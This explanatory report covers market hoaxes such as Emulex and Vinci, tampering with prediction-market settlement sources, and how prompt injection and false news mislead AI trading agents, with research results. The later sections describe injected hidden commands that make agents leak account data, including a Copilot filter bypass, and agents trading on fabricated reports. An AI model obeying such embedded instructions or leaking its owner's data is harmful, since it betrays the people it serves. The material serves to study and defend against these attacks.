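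Emulex's shares fell 59%, from $103.94 to $43. The Los Angeles Times' *Man Accused in Emulex Hoax Is Released on Bail* gives 62%, which fits a starting price of $113, the previous day's level. The shares had already lost about 8% when the headline appeared. Some of that loss may have come from selling by the few people who saw the release on Internet Wire itself.

Jakob profited from both the fall and the recovery. He bought back the borrowed shares before the halt for a profit of over $54,000, which implies that he paid about $62 each. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold the following Monday for a profit of over $186,000. More than three quarters of his $241,000 gain came from the recovery.

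Authorities estimated that investors lost about $50 million, roughly 200 times what Jakob made. Nearly all of what they lost must have gone to buyers who had nothing to do with the hoax.

The SEC filed its complaint six days after the false release, and FBI agents arrested Jakob. He pleaded guilty on 29 December 2000 to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001). In August 2001 a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

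In the civil case, the court ordered him to hand over about $353,000, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). That amount includes his $241,000 gain and the $97,000 loss he avoided, and the rest is probably interest. He also had to pay a penalty of $102,642.

### Five later false reports

The five false reports in this table spread through different channels. None has led to a proven trading profit for its author, and at least one was probably a mistake.

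| False report | Channel | Price move | Known gain | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting scandal at Vinci, 22 November 2016 | Emailed press release, relayed by Bloomberg and other agencies | Vinci down 18.28% in eight minutes; closed down 3.78% | None; author unknown | A Bloomberg journalist recalled an earlier fake, and Vinci denied the story |
| Free insulin from Eli Lilly, 10 November 2022 | Impostor Twitter account with a paid verification badge | Lilly down about 4% the next day | None | Lilly disowned the account |
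| Explosion near the Pentagon, 22 May 2023 | Fake image on Twitter | S&P 500 down about 0.3% for a few minutes | None | Local fire department denied it |
| SEC approval of bitcoin funds, 9 January 2024 | The SEC's own hijacked account on X, formerly Twitter | Bitcoin up over $1,000, then down over $2,000 | About $50,000 in hacking fees; no trading profit shown | The SEC regained the account and disowned the post |
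| 90-day pause in American tariffs, 7 April 2025 | Posts on X, then CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 swung about 8% in about 30 minutes | None | White House denied it |

The most fully documented case is that of Vinci, a French construction group. The AMF, France's market regulator, reconstructed the afternoon of the hoax almost minute by minute in its *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). At 16:05 Bloomberg's Paris office received an email that looked like a Vinci press release. It announced serious accounting irregularities, a net loss and the dismissal of the finance director. Two journalists responsible for real-time headlines published the first one about a minute later, before they had finished reading the 590-word release.

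At 16:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned them that Bloomberg had received a fake Vinci release in 2014, and noticed that the web address in the new release was not the company's. Vinci's real spokesman denied the story at 16:10, and Bloomberg began deleting its headlines at 16:14. A denial that arrived in Vinci's name at 16:27 was also fake. Vinci published its genuine denial on its website at 17:02.

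Bloomberg's journalists called the telephone number printed on the release and reached someone who falsely confirmed that it was real, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021). Because they doubted who they had been talking to, the head of the Paris office called Vinci's real head of communications, whom she knew personally. Only the second call was an independent check, since the number for the first came from the release.

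Bloomberg also had software that marked emails from unrecognised senders in red. At the time, it recognised the addresses of only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index. Vinci was not among them, so a genuine Vinci release would have triggered the same warning as the fake. Such frequent false alarms give a person in a hurry little reason to stop. One of the journalists did not use the software, the other used it only for different functions, and anyone could dismiss the warning with a click.

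The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing information that it should have known was false. Bloomberg argued that European law protects journalists who relay a false report in good faith, unless they profit from it or mean to mislead the market. The appeal court rejected this argument. It held that judges must consider press freedom and the profession's codes, but that those codes require journalists to check a source before publishing. It reduced the fine to €3 million, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, left that amount in place in *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024).

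Investors who sold on the false news about Vinci lost €6.5 million. Nobody knows whether its author profited, because prosecutors closed the criminal inquiry without identifying the author. The hoax may have been for profit, but a grudge against Vinci would explain the evidence equally well.

The exchange's automatic safeguards slowed the fall but did not prevent it. Trading in a large French share stopped whenever the price moved outside a 10% band. According to the AMF, these halts interrupted trading in Vinci twice as the price fell and once as it rose again. The AMF later asked Euronext, which operates the exchange, to consider a narrower band and a minimum length for each halt.

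The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* describes the hijacking of the account as part of a conspiracy to manipulate the value of bitcoin. Eric Council Jr., the only conspirator it names, took control of the phone number linked to the account, and others then published the post. The department says his co-conspirators paid him in bitcoin. He admitted receiving about $50,000 for this kind of work, and in May 2025 a judge ordered him to forfeit that sum and sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

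Council was therefore paid whether or not the price moved. If anyone profited from trading, it was probably someone else in the group, whose trades are not public.

The false post announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade like shares. Investors had expected the approval for weeks, and the SEC did approve the funds the day after the post. Neither the content nor the account name would have shown that the post was false.

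The tariff report was plausible for similar reasons. Share prices had been falling because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs, and on the morning of 7 April 2025 a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, about a 90-day pause. The false headline apparently began with one person misreading Hassett's answer, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). If so, it was an error rather than a hoax, although somebody could still have traded on it knowing it was wrong. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries other than China.

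Euronews (2025) traced the earliest post it could find to an account with about 800 followers. About a minute later the claim appeared on an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg News, as GBH (2025) reported. Presenters on the business channel CNBC discussed the claim on air, and Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC. The S&P 500 rose by over 7%, then lost nearly all of that gain after the White House called the story fake, according to Fortune (2025).

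Anyone who waited for a second source that morning would soon have had one, and Reuters would have been a third, but all three seem to have been repeating the same claim. Euronews found that the Walter Bloomberg post had credited Reuters, so the sourcing was circular if the post came first. CNBC and Reuters are careful organisations by most standards, but their reports added no independent evidence that a pause was coming.

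Profit seems an unlikely motive for the other two reports in the table. The Lilly post looks like a protest against the price of insulin, and nobody has publicly linked the Pentagon image to a trade. The Lilly post's effect on the company's share price is also hard to judge, because the shares fell mainly on the following day, when other large drug makers also fell.

### Whether machines were reading

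Public records do not show that a news-reading algorithm traded on any of these reports. The SEC's releases on Emulex and the Justice Department's on the hijacked account mention no such algorithm, and the AMF explains the fall in Vinci's share price by saying that such news would lead investors to sell. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that no programs took part, because investigators needed to show that the information was false and that it affected the price, whether the sellers were people or programs.

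On the tariff headline, Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that misleading headlines triggered high-frequency trading. But fast programs may have been following prices instead of reading headlines. Hunsader believed most of them were following prices in 2013.

PolitiFact found that the market began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first of the X posts it examined, so programs reading those posts could not have started the rise. One of the larger accounts said its post came from a news headline but did not name the outlet, so traders may have seen the claim somewhere else first. The rise may also have begun for an unrelated reason and grown once the posts appeared.

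A fast fall in a share price does not prove that machines were involved. Emulex fell 59% in 16 minutes in 2000. If simple keyword programs began around 2004, as Rogow's sources suggested, people reading headlines were enough to start that fall. Vinci's smaller fall could have happened the same way, but by 2016 many firms were buying news with scores attached, and at least some of their programs probably sold.

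A hoax misleads people and programs in the same direction, so it has no equivalent of the scoring errors that von Beschwitz and colleagues used to separate the two. Investigators would instead need order records and would have to know how each firm decided to trade.

Wang and Saxena showed the false Emulex release to three present-day language models, each managing a shareholding, and all three sold everything. This is evidence about how such a release might spread today, when more of its readers are machines, but not about who sold in 2000.

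### Bets that settle from a record

A false report about a company can move its share price only if a person or program trades on it. In a prediction market, where people bet on events, a false record can determine who gets paid even if nobody believes it.

To avoid arguments about what happened, an event contract often names in advance the source that will settle the bet, such as an official statistic. If the contract pays $1, the rule is:

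payout of a "yes" contract = $1 if the named source shows the event by the deadline, and $0 otherwise

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the county's fire register lists a fire at Halbrook's factory by Friday night. The factory is obviously intact, so "yes" costs only 2 cents. On Friday evening a clerk enters a fire by mistake. Under a literal reading of the rule, everyone who holds "yes" receives $1, and everyone who paid 98 cents for "no" loses it. A false news story about a fire could have moved the price for a few minutes, but a denial would have brought it back. Correcting the register on Saturday may be too late to change the payout.

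Something close to this happened in November 2025 on Polymarket, a large prediction market. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, users had put $1.3 million into a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. The contract relied on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation.

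According to a copy of the rule on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, the capture counts as complete if any part of one road intersection is shaded red on the map by 11:59 pm Eastern time. The bet would still pay if Russia later lost the intersection. Apart from a clause about a negotiated settlement, the outcome depended only on how the map was shaded.

Shortly before the bet was settled, somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance through the intersection. Polymarket paid the winners, and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning. Some winners made as much as 33,000%, which means they had bought "yes" for about a third of a cent. At that price, other traders were putting the chance of a capture at roughly 0.3%, and the edit did not need to persuade them otherwise.

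The ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and apologised to its readers, but its statement does not mention a motive or betting. It dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance appeared just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, most of a day earlier. The ISW should be better placed to know when its own map changed, and its timing also fits the deadline.

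The ISW removed one researcher's name from its maps and website on 18 November. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the ISW had fired the researcher, which the ISW did not confirm. No public evidence shows that whoever made the edit placed a bet or shared in the winnings. The timing makes a connection with the contract likely, but confirming it would require knowing who owned the winning accounts.

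Some Polymarket users suspect it had happened before. They point to an ISW map from 29 October, just before another bet settled, that showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk. Two rival maps showed no such advance. This is much weaker evidence, because mapmakers often disagree about a front line and people who have lost a bet have a reason to suspect cheating.

The ISW told 404 Media that it strongly objects to anyone settling bets with its maps. It now puts a note on the map while staff are making changes and replaces it with another once the day's version is final. These notes would help a prediction market only if it waited for the final version before settling contracts, which the Myrnohrad rule did not require.

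A suspected case from 2026 involves a temperature sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport that belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Polymarket reportedly used this sensor alone to settle its bets on the temperature in Paris. On 6 April the reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, according to Euronews (2026), when the general expectation had been 18°C. One user who had bet heavily on more than 21°C made almost €30,000.

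DL News dates a second jump to 15 April, while Euronews dates it to 19 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) found that on each of the two days, people bet more than twice that month's usual amount on Paris temperatures. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station and its data, and the service then filed a complaint for tampering with an automated data system. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that French police were investigating by late April.

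The complaint is an allegation, and a trader can win an unlikely bet honestly. But Météo-France said it was relying partly on physical findings from the instrument, which are better evidence than a suspicious profit. If someone tampered with the sensor, a program that had forecast the day's weather correctly would have lost its bet. Other weather data for 6 April showed different temperatures, so a contract that required a matching reading from a second station would probably not have paid out.

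## Hidden instructions and false evidence

The edited war map and the suspect thermometer supplied wrong facts, and a program could lose money just by trusting them. Text can also harm an AI agent by containing instructions that the agent follows, which is called prompt injection. AI companies have worked hard on this problem, and by the second half of 2026 the best models resisted it well. This progress does little to protect a trading agent from a false news story.

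### How a web page can give orders

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. The operator's instructions, such as how to manage a brokerage account, usually come first. The user's request follows, and then whatever the agent's tools have fetched, such as web pages, emails and headlines. Special markers divide these parts, but nothing inside the model strictly enforces the divisions. The model has only learned in training to treat the parts differently, and it sometimes fails to.

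An AI agent is useful largely because it follows instructions in ordinary English, but a web page can also contain such instructions, and the agent may follow them. Keyword programs don't have this problem, because a headline can only make them trade or not trade.

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else puts an instruction in a page, email or document that the agent later reads. Suppose a Halbrook shareholder asks an agent to summarise an article about pumps, and the page contains hidden text instructing AI agents to send their owner's account details to a stranger. The shareholder sees only the article, but the agent also reads the hidden text and may follow it. Indirect injection is the main worry for trading agents, since customers have little reason to attack their own accounts.

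Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into misusing authority that the attacker lacks. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how this can expose private data when an agent reads something the attacker controls, has access to private information, and can send it elsewhere. A Robinhood customer's agent can already see private account data, so if it also browses the web and sends email, an attacker could use it to steal that data.

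### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Franklin and colleagues collect several tests from 2025 in which agents were easy to mislead. Verma and Yadav put instructions into the code of 280 web pages, which changed models' summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. In banking scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, Alizadeh and colleagues found that simple injected instructions made agents email personal details to an attacker about 20% of the time on average. In WASP, a test for web agents, injections at least partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's whole task much less often.

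In late 2025 Anthropic reported much lower attack success rates for agents that use a web browser. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Older safeguards around the model reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 12.0% to 2.4%. Most of the protection therefore came from software around the model. A customer who connects the same model to a brokerage through another program may not have that software.

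The rates fell again in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result up to then on a prompt injection test from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

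These percentages count different things. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 76% chance in 100. These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent. Still, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts is probably much better for the defender than 1.4% per attempt, even though the number is larger.

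Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also uncertain, because a true success rate of 2% would still produce no successes about 7% of the time. The result is good evidence that attacks like those in the test now rarely work, but a new kind of attack might still succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

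Anthropic also has more recent rates than those from July. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November system card that again covers prompt injection in agents. All the rates given here since late 2025 are for Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence about agents that run on other models.

Researchers have also found the weakness in products already in use, though in cases that involved private data rather than trades. Franklin and colleagues cite a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, bypass its filters and send out all the private material it was working with. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* mentions a ChatGPT bug that let attackers reach sensitive email data.

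### What the defences guarantee

Developers can train a model to rank the instructions it receives, normally putting the operator above the user and giving no authority to text that tools have fetched. They train it on many examples of conflicting instructions, such as a web page that contradicts the operator, and reward it for following the operator. The model then rarely obeys web pages, but this training doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks unlike those it was trained on. Developers therefore publish attack success rates rather than proofs that attacks are impossible.

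The software around the model can also mark outside text, for example by putting a random code that outsiders can't guess before and after each page. The operator then tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text. The software can guarantee that the mark is present, but whether the model follows that rule still depends on training.

Separating the plan from untrusted data gives a firmer guarantee. One model writes out the steps from only the operator's instructions and the user's request, before any outside text arrives. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools. It can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as a date or a company's name, and ordinary code then carries out the steps. A command hidden in a web page cannot add a step, because the list is already final, but it might still make the second model fill in a blank wrongly. The agent is also less flexible,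 since it cannot add a new kind of check when a report is surprising.

Restricting an agent's tools, for example by giving it no way to withdraw money, limits the damage even if an attack completely fools the model. Robinhood's separate account for agents works on this principle. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advised people to give agents only the minimum access they need. But a trading agent needs at least the ability to trade, so an attack could still trick it into making bad trades.

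Franklin and colleagues also suggest scanners that search incoming text for hidden instructions, much as antivirus software searches files. Such a scanner may miss a false news story, because the story may contain no hidden instructions.

### When every defence works and the trade is still wrong

Suppose a careful customer owns 80 Halbrook shares and uses an agent with all four defences. The customer has asked it to protect the account against bad news, and the planner has written this plan:

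1. Fetch new posts and headlines about companies in the account.
2. Have the reading model fill in three blanks for each item: the company, the event, and whether the damage is minor or severe.
3. If a company in the account has suffered severe damage, sell its shares.

The agent's tools can fetch news and trade shares in this one account, and nothing else.

The false post about the factory fire now arrives on a page that also contains a hidden command to send the customer's account numbers to a stranger. The software marks the whole page as outside text, and the reading model ignores the command. The prompt injection would have failed even if the model had tried to obey, because the model had no tool for sending anything and the plan contained no such step.

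The reading model then fills in the blanks with Halbrook Pumps, a factory fire and severe damage. This summarizes the post accurately, so ordinary code carries out the third step and sells all 80 shares. If the shares sell for $46.50 each, the average price in the earlier example where half the buyers left, the customer is $280 worse off once Halbrook denies the story and the price returns to $50.

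All four defences worked as designed. They control who can give the agent orders and what it can do. The post contained bad news rather than an order, and the customer had already told the agent to act on bad news.

In symbols, the planner chooses a plan p before the agent reads any news x, and the agent's trade is p(x). Separation guarantees that x cannot change p. But x can still change p(x), and the customer wants it to, because the agent is supposed to trade on the news.

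Separation can even limit a hidden command to the effect of a false story. If a command caused the reading model to report a severe fire that the visible page never mentioned, the agent would sell the same 80 shares it would sell after a false story about Halbrook.

Keyword programs are immune to prompt injection, but a false headline can still make them sell. Defences against prompt injection are therefore not enough to protect an agent from false headlines. That protection has to come from checking whether a report is true or limiting how much the agent can trade.

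In Wang and Saxena's main experiment, false information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while injected commands did so in only 14%. They therefore argue that a good score on a prompt injection test doesn't make a model safe to use as a trader. The two categories overlap slightly, because one of their five kinds of false information presents a few selected market indicators and tells the agent to decide on those alone, which is an instruction.

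Measuring whether false evidence has misled an agent also involves a choice about caution. The researchers behind *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) put malicious text into one, three or five of the ten passages that an agent retrieved for a question. They wrote it in a formal academic style, in the neutral style of a news agency, or as a hedged rumour. Their measure, the drift rate, leaves out questions that the agent declined to answer:

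drift rate = wrong answers / all answers given

The drift rate excludes declined questions, so an agent that declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 40 wrong has a drift rate of 25%. Excluding them sensibly avoids penalising an agent for admitting doubt. It suits trading less well, because an agent that holds its shares while in doubt still loses money if the fire was real.

Responsibility for the loss is also unclear. Franklin and colleagues call it an open legal question whether the operator, the model provider or the website's owner would be liable if a compromised agent committed a financial crime. In the Halbrook example, nobody compromised the agent or broke into the account, and the agent did roughly what the customer had asked. Under Robinhood's risk notice, the customer would bear the loss.

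### Six kinds of trap

Franklin and colleagues use the term "agent trap" for online content designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. They sort traps into six classes by the part of the system each one attacks. Their survey reports no new experiments and relies on other researchers' evidence, and some classes have much more evidence than others.

| Class | Target | What it might look like for Halbrook | Evidence in the survey |
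|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | A page about pumps contains a command that people can't see | Many tests on models and web agents |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Loaded wording makes an ordinary quarter look disastrous | Tests of how wording and context bias models, including shopping agents |
| Cognitive state | Memory and stored documents | A false fire report stays in the agent's files and resurfaces months later | Tests with false documents and corrupted memories |
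| Behavioural control | Actions | A message in plain view orders the agent to reveal account details | Tests on several kinds of agent, and the Copilot case |
| Systemic | Many agents together | One false report sets off selling by many agents | Past crashes, economic theory and early experiments on groups of agents |
| Human in the loop | The person supervising | The agent sends so many requests that its owner approves them without reading | An incident report and suggestive examples |

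Prompt injection counts as content injection when the command is hidden and as behavioural control when it is visible. Information injection is harder to place, but it is closer to knowledge poisoning than to semantic manipulation. Knowledge poisoning is a cognitive state trap that puts false statements into documents the agent will later retrieve and treat as fact. Semantic manipulation works without overt commands, but the survey's examples mostly involve slanted wording, not invented events.

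Wang and Saxena distinguish their attack from knowledge poisoning, which they say requires the ability to change a curated collection of documents. Someone who invents a fire only has to post about it. Franklin and colleagues define knowledge poisoning more broadly, to include false content on public web pages that programs collect. Under their definition, the Halbrook post would probably count once a data company had stored it.

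Many false reports would not count as agent traps, because nobody designed them for AI agents. Jakob aimed the false Emulex release at investors, but present-day language models also sold shares in response to it. Checking for signs that a text targets machines would not have caught the release.

In their survey, Franklin and colleagues class the scenario of a fabricated financial report as a systemic trap. Some agents read the report and sell, which lowers the price. Other agents react to the lower price by selling too, which lowers it further and prompts more selling. Franklin and colleagues call this an interdependence cascade and treat it separately from a congestion trap, in which one signal makes many similar agents do the same thing at once, such as selling after a false headline. The false Halbrook post could cause both.

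The cascade scenario is mostly conjecture. The survey cites no experiment in which a fabricated report caused a cascade among AI trading agents. Its main historical example, the crash of May 2010, is good evidence that connected programs can make a fall in prices worse. But the crash began with a real order, not a false report, and the programs were not language models.

The survey also cites Gu and colleagues (2024), who studied how a specially altered image could spread from one AI agent to another until almost all of them had lost their safeguards. This is more direct evidence that a problem can spread through a population of agents, but a false financial report would have to work differently, by convincing agents or moving a price they follow.

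In a post on X quoted by The Decoder, Franklin wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" because every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The survey is more cautious. It describes systemic traps and those aimed at human supervisors as more theoretical, and one systemic trap, which splits a command into harmless-looking pieces, as currently more hypothetical. The cautious version is easier to defend, because researchers have demonstrated some of the parts that a cascade would need, but this does not show that one fabricated report could crash a market.

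## What happens when AI agents are given false news

Six papers published between December 2025 and November 2026 describe tests of how AI agents respond to false news. The researchers gave false news to agents that trade or make forecasts, then compared their decisions with those the same agents made without it. The tests used stored news and past or made-up market data, so nobody traded real money. Most of the agents often acted on the false news, but the rates depended heavily on the model, the task and what the researchers counted as a success.

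### Ten thousand trading decisions

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena ran the largest of the trading experiments. False information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, and injected instructions changed 14%. Wang and Saxena wrote 25 short pieces of false information and 20 texts containing instructions, and gave each text to the agent ten times for each of 15 American stocks. This produced 3,750 runs with false information and 3,000 with instructions. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

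Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was old by late 2026. Wang and Saxena chose it because private investors would want a fast, cheap model.

For each stock, the agent first made a decision from market data and ordinary news, and this decision served as the baseline. The attack success rate for a false text a is then:

attack success rate = (1/R) × Σ 1[π(m, x + a) ≠ π₀(m, x)]

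As before, m is the market data and x is the ordinary news. R is the number of runs with the false text. The term in square brackets is 1 if a run's decision differs from the baseline π₀ and 0 if not, and Σ adds up these values. Only the action and the number of shares are compared, so a change in the planned stop-loss price doesn't count.

Suppose an agent with 80 Halbrook shares would normally hold them. In ten runs with the false post about the fire, it sells all 80 shares six times, sells ten shares once, and holds three times. The attack success rate is 70%, because a sale of ten shares counts as much as a sale of 80.

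An agent can also change its decision by chance. To check for this, Wang and Saxena ran each stock ten more times without any false text, and the decision stayed the same in all 150 runs. Chance therefore explains almost none of the 62%.

The control runs added no text, though, so they don't show how often a genuine report would have changed the decision. The 62% therefore measures how strongly the agent responds to news it can't check, and an agent that ignored all news would score zero.

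The figure for injected instructions is slightly too low because a quarter of these texts tried to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. Excluding those texts, the rate is 16%, and false information is 3.8 times as effective as instructions, not 4.5 times.

Trivial changes also do not seem to have inflated the results, even though every changed decision counted as a success. In 95% of the successful runs, the agent switched actions, such as from holding to selling. In the rest, it changed only the size of the order, by at least 67 shares.

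The changes mostly went the way an attacker would want. In a separate set of 990 runs, where each false report was clearly good or bad news for the company, the agent changed its decision 543 times. In 474 of those runs, it bought after good news or sold after bad news. In another 60, it canceled a planned purchase after bad news. Only nine changes went in the wrong direction. This consistency is stronger evidence that an attacker can control the agent's decisions than the success rate alone.

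The agent's ordinary instructions also made a large difference. On five stocks, the attack's average success rate was 70% when Wang and Saxena told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when they told it to be conservative. But a conservative agent trades less on all news, so it also misses some trades on true news.

### What the agent checked

The agent was good at checking which company a report was about. When a false report named a different company from the one the agent was deciding about, the agent changed its decision in only 7% of runs. The news service that mistook NetSuite for the subject of a partner's press release did worse at this.

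The agent responded to signs of credibility in the report's wording and did not check whether the report was true. When Wang and Saxena removed those signs but left the claim unchanged, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, though the exact percentages are uncertain because each version ran only five times on a single stock.

Genuine urgent news carries the same signs, so removing them from every item would make the agent miss real events as well as false ones.

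The agent still changed its decision every time when Wang and Saxena surrounded the false report with up to 240 headlines of general market news. None of those headlines contradicted the report, however. Reading 240 headlines about interest rates would not make a person doubt a report of a fire at Halbrook's factory. A denial from the company would be a better test, which Wang and Saxena leave for future work.

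Larger models resisted false texts somewhat better. Five of the most effective texts succeeded in 65% of runs with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with the larger GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. Each figure comes from 75 runs, so the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is about one run.

The two larger models had similar totals but differed in what fooled them. GPT-4o was never fooled by invented market indicators, because it detected that they contradicted the real data it had. But it acted in 93% of runs on invented events, which nothing in its data contradicted. GPT-5 acted on the invented events in only 43% of runs but was fooled by the false indicators in 60%. Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is not a defence. That is fair as a warning, but a fall from 93% to 43% on invented events is a real improvement, even in a small test.

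In nearly all of these runs, a label marked the false text as adversarial. Wang and Saxena compared four models from three companies and found that the label's effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the label was present, but it changed its decision in 46% of runs when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 34% of runs with the label and 60% without it. The rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed close to 70% either way.

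False news in the real world has no warning label, so a test that adds one can make a cautious model look immune. This comparison used only the 12 texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so its unlabelled rates of 46% to 72% are not averages for false news in general.

### A fake headline and four old hoaxes

In their September 2026 paper, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each model managed 300 shares of a large American company. The researchers varied the recent price change, whether the position was losing money, and whether the model saw one unsourced headline saying regulators were investigating the company. Each model made 324 decisions, half of them with the headline.

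After the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold in all of them. They almost always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, so the false report accounts for all its sales. The other two sometimes sold without it when the price had already fallen and their position was losing money, but much less often.

Two other kinds of bad news had a similar effect on Luna and DeepSeek, the two models that received them. The effect also held under a different set of instructions, which copied published designs where several analysts report to a trader. In each combination of news and instructions, Luna sold in at least 20 of 27 cases and DeepSeek in at least 25, so the result doesn't depend on one headline or one prompt.

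Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold.

| Replayed hoax | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4-flash | gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, with one name changed | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

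Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those replies it said the item needed confirmation. That was the right response, because a real explosion would soon have produced other reports.

But Luna was not always this cautious. It sold every time after the Emulex release, and usually after a headline that named no source. One possible reason is that news of accounting trouble often begins with a single announcement, so the lack of other reports seems less suspicious. Another is that Luna had learned about the famous hoaxes in training and was more cautious with similar stories.

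The Gemini model sold in only 28% of decisions when given the AP tweet in its original wording, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. After Wang and Saxena changed one name, it sold in 96%. The model had apparently recognised a famous tweet without being able to judge the claim in it, so famous hoaxes are a poor test of how a model will respond to a new one.

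In all these tests, the model had to give a single order to buy, sell or hold. It could hold if a report seemed doubtful, but it could not search for another source, as many real agents can. Wang and Saxena also used the measured rates to set the behavior of hundreds of agents in a simulated market, which tests whether such sales can move a price.

### Why returns are a poor measure

An agent that believed false news made less money in the first study to measure the effect, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave agents $5,000 each and replayed October's prices for about 100 large companies listed on Nasdaq. One agent, which chose its own tools and actions, earned 7.81% over the month without news, 11.59% with genuine news, and 5.26% when the researchers added false news. The false news therefore cost it about $317 compared with genuine news alone.

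This is weak evidence of how much false news usually costs. It covers one month and ignores trading fees. With genuine news, the agent at one point had almost 80% of its money in a single stock, so one lucky choice could explain much of the 11.59%.

A second agent in the study followed a fixed sequence of steps and earned a 5.83% return when given false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal return, but in their other tests the same type of agent earned 0.91% and 0.99% when nobody interfered with it. If those figures are comparable, this type of agent earned several times as much with false news as without it.

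The researchers also ran a test without false news, in which they made the first agent believe that it owned none of a certain stock. The agent therefore kept buying more of it, which raised its return from 7.81% to 9.83%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, also found that manipulated news affected an agent's decisions much more than its returns. They tested an agent that traded Bitcoin once a day for 60 days in spring 2023, and made small changes to genuine news rather than inventing whole events. The changes altered 16 of the 60 decisions (26.67%), but the agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%.

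They also tried three existing methods of producing misleading text, which changed between nine and 13 decisions and raised the agent's return to between 40% and 53%. The false news made the agent buy or sell on different days, and some of those days happened to be better for trading.

The 26.67% is much lower than Wang and Saxena's 62%, probably because a small change to a real story is a weaker reason to trade than an invented disaster. False news explains only part of the 26.67%, because Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without the changed instructions, 14 decisions changed.

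The agent's decisions changed on only 11 days when it also received a summary of past price movements. Price history might help an agent resist misleading news, but the difference is only five decisions, so it could easily be chance.

In their October study, Wang and Saxena started their agent with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money, and had it trade six stocks over two months. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average, because it bought shares that mostly rose. One stock produced more than half of that gain. Repeated false bad news cost the agent $309 on average.

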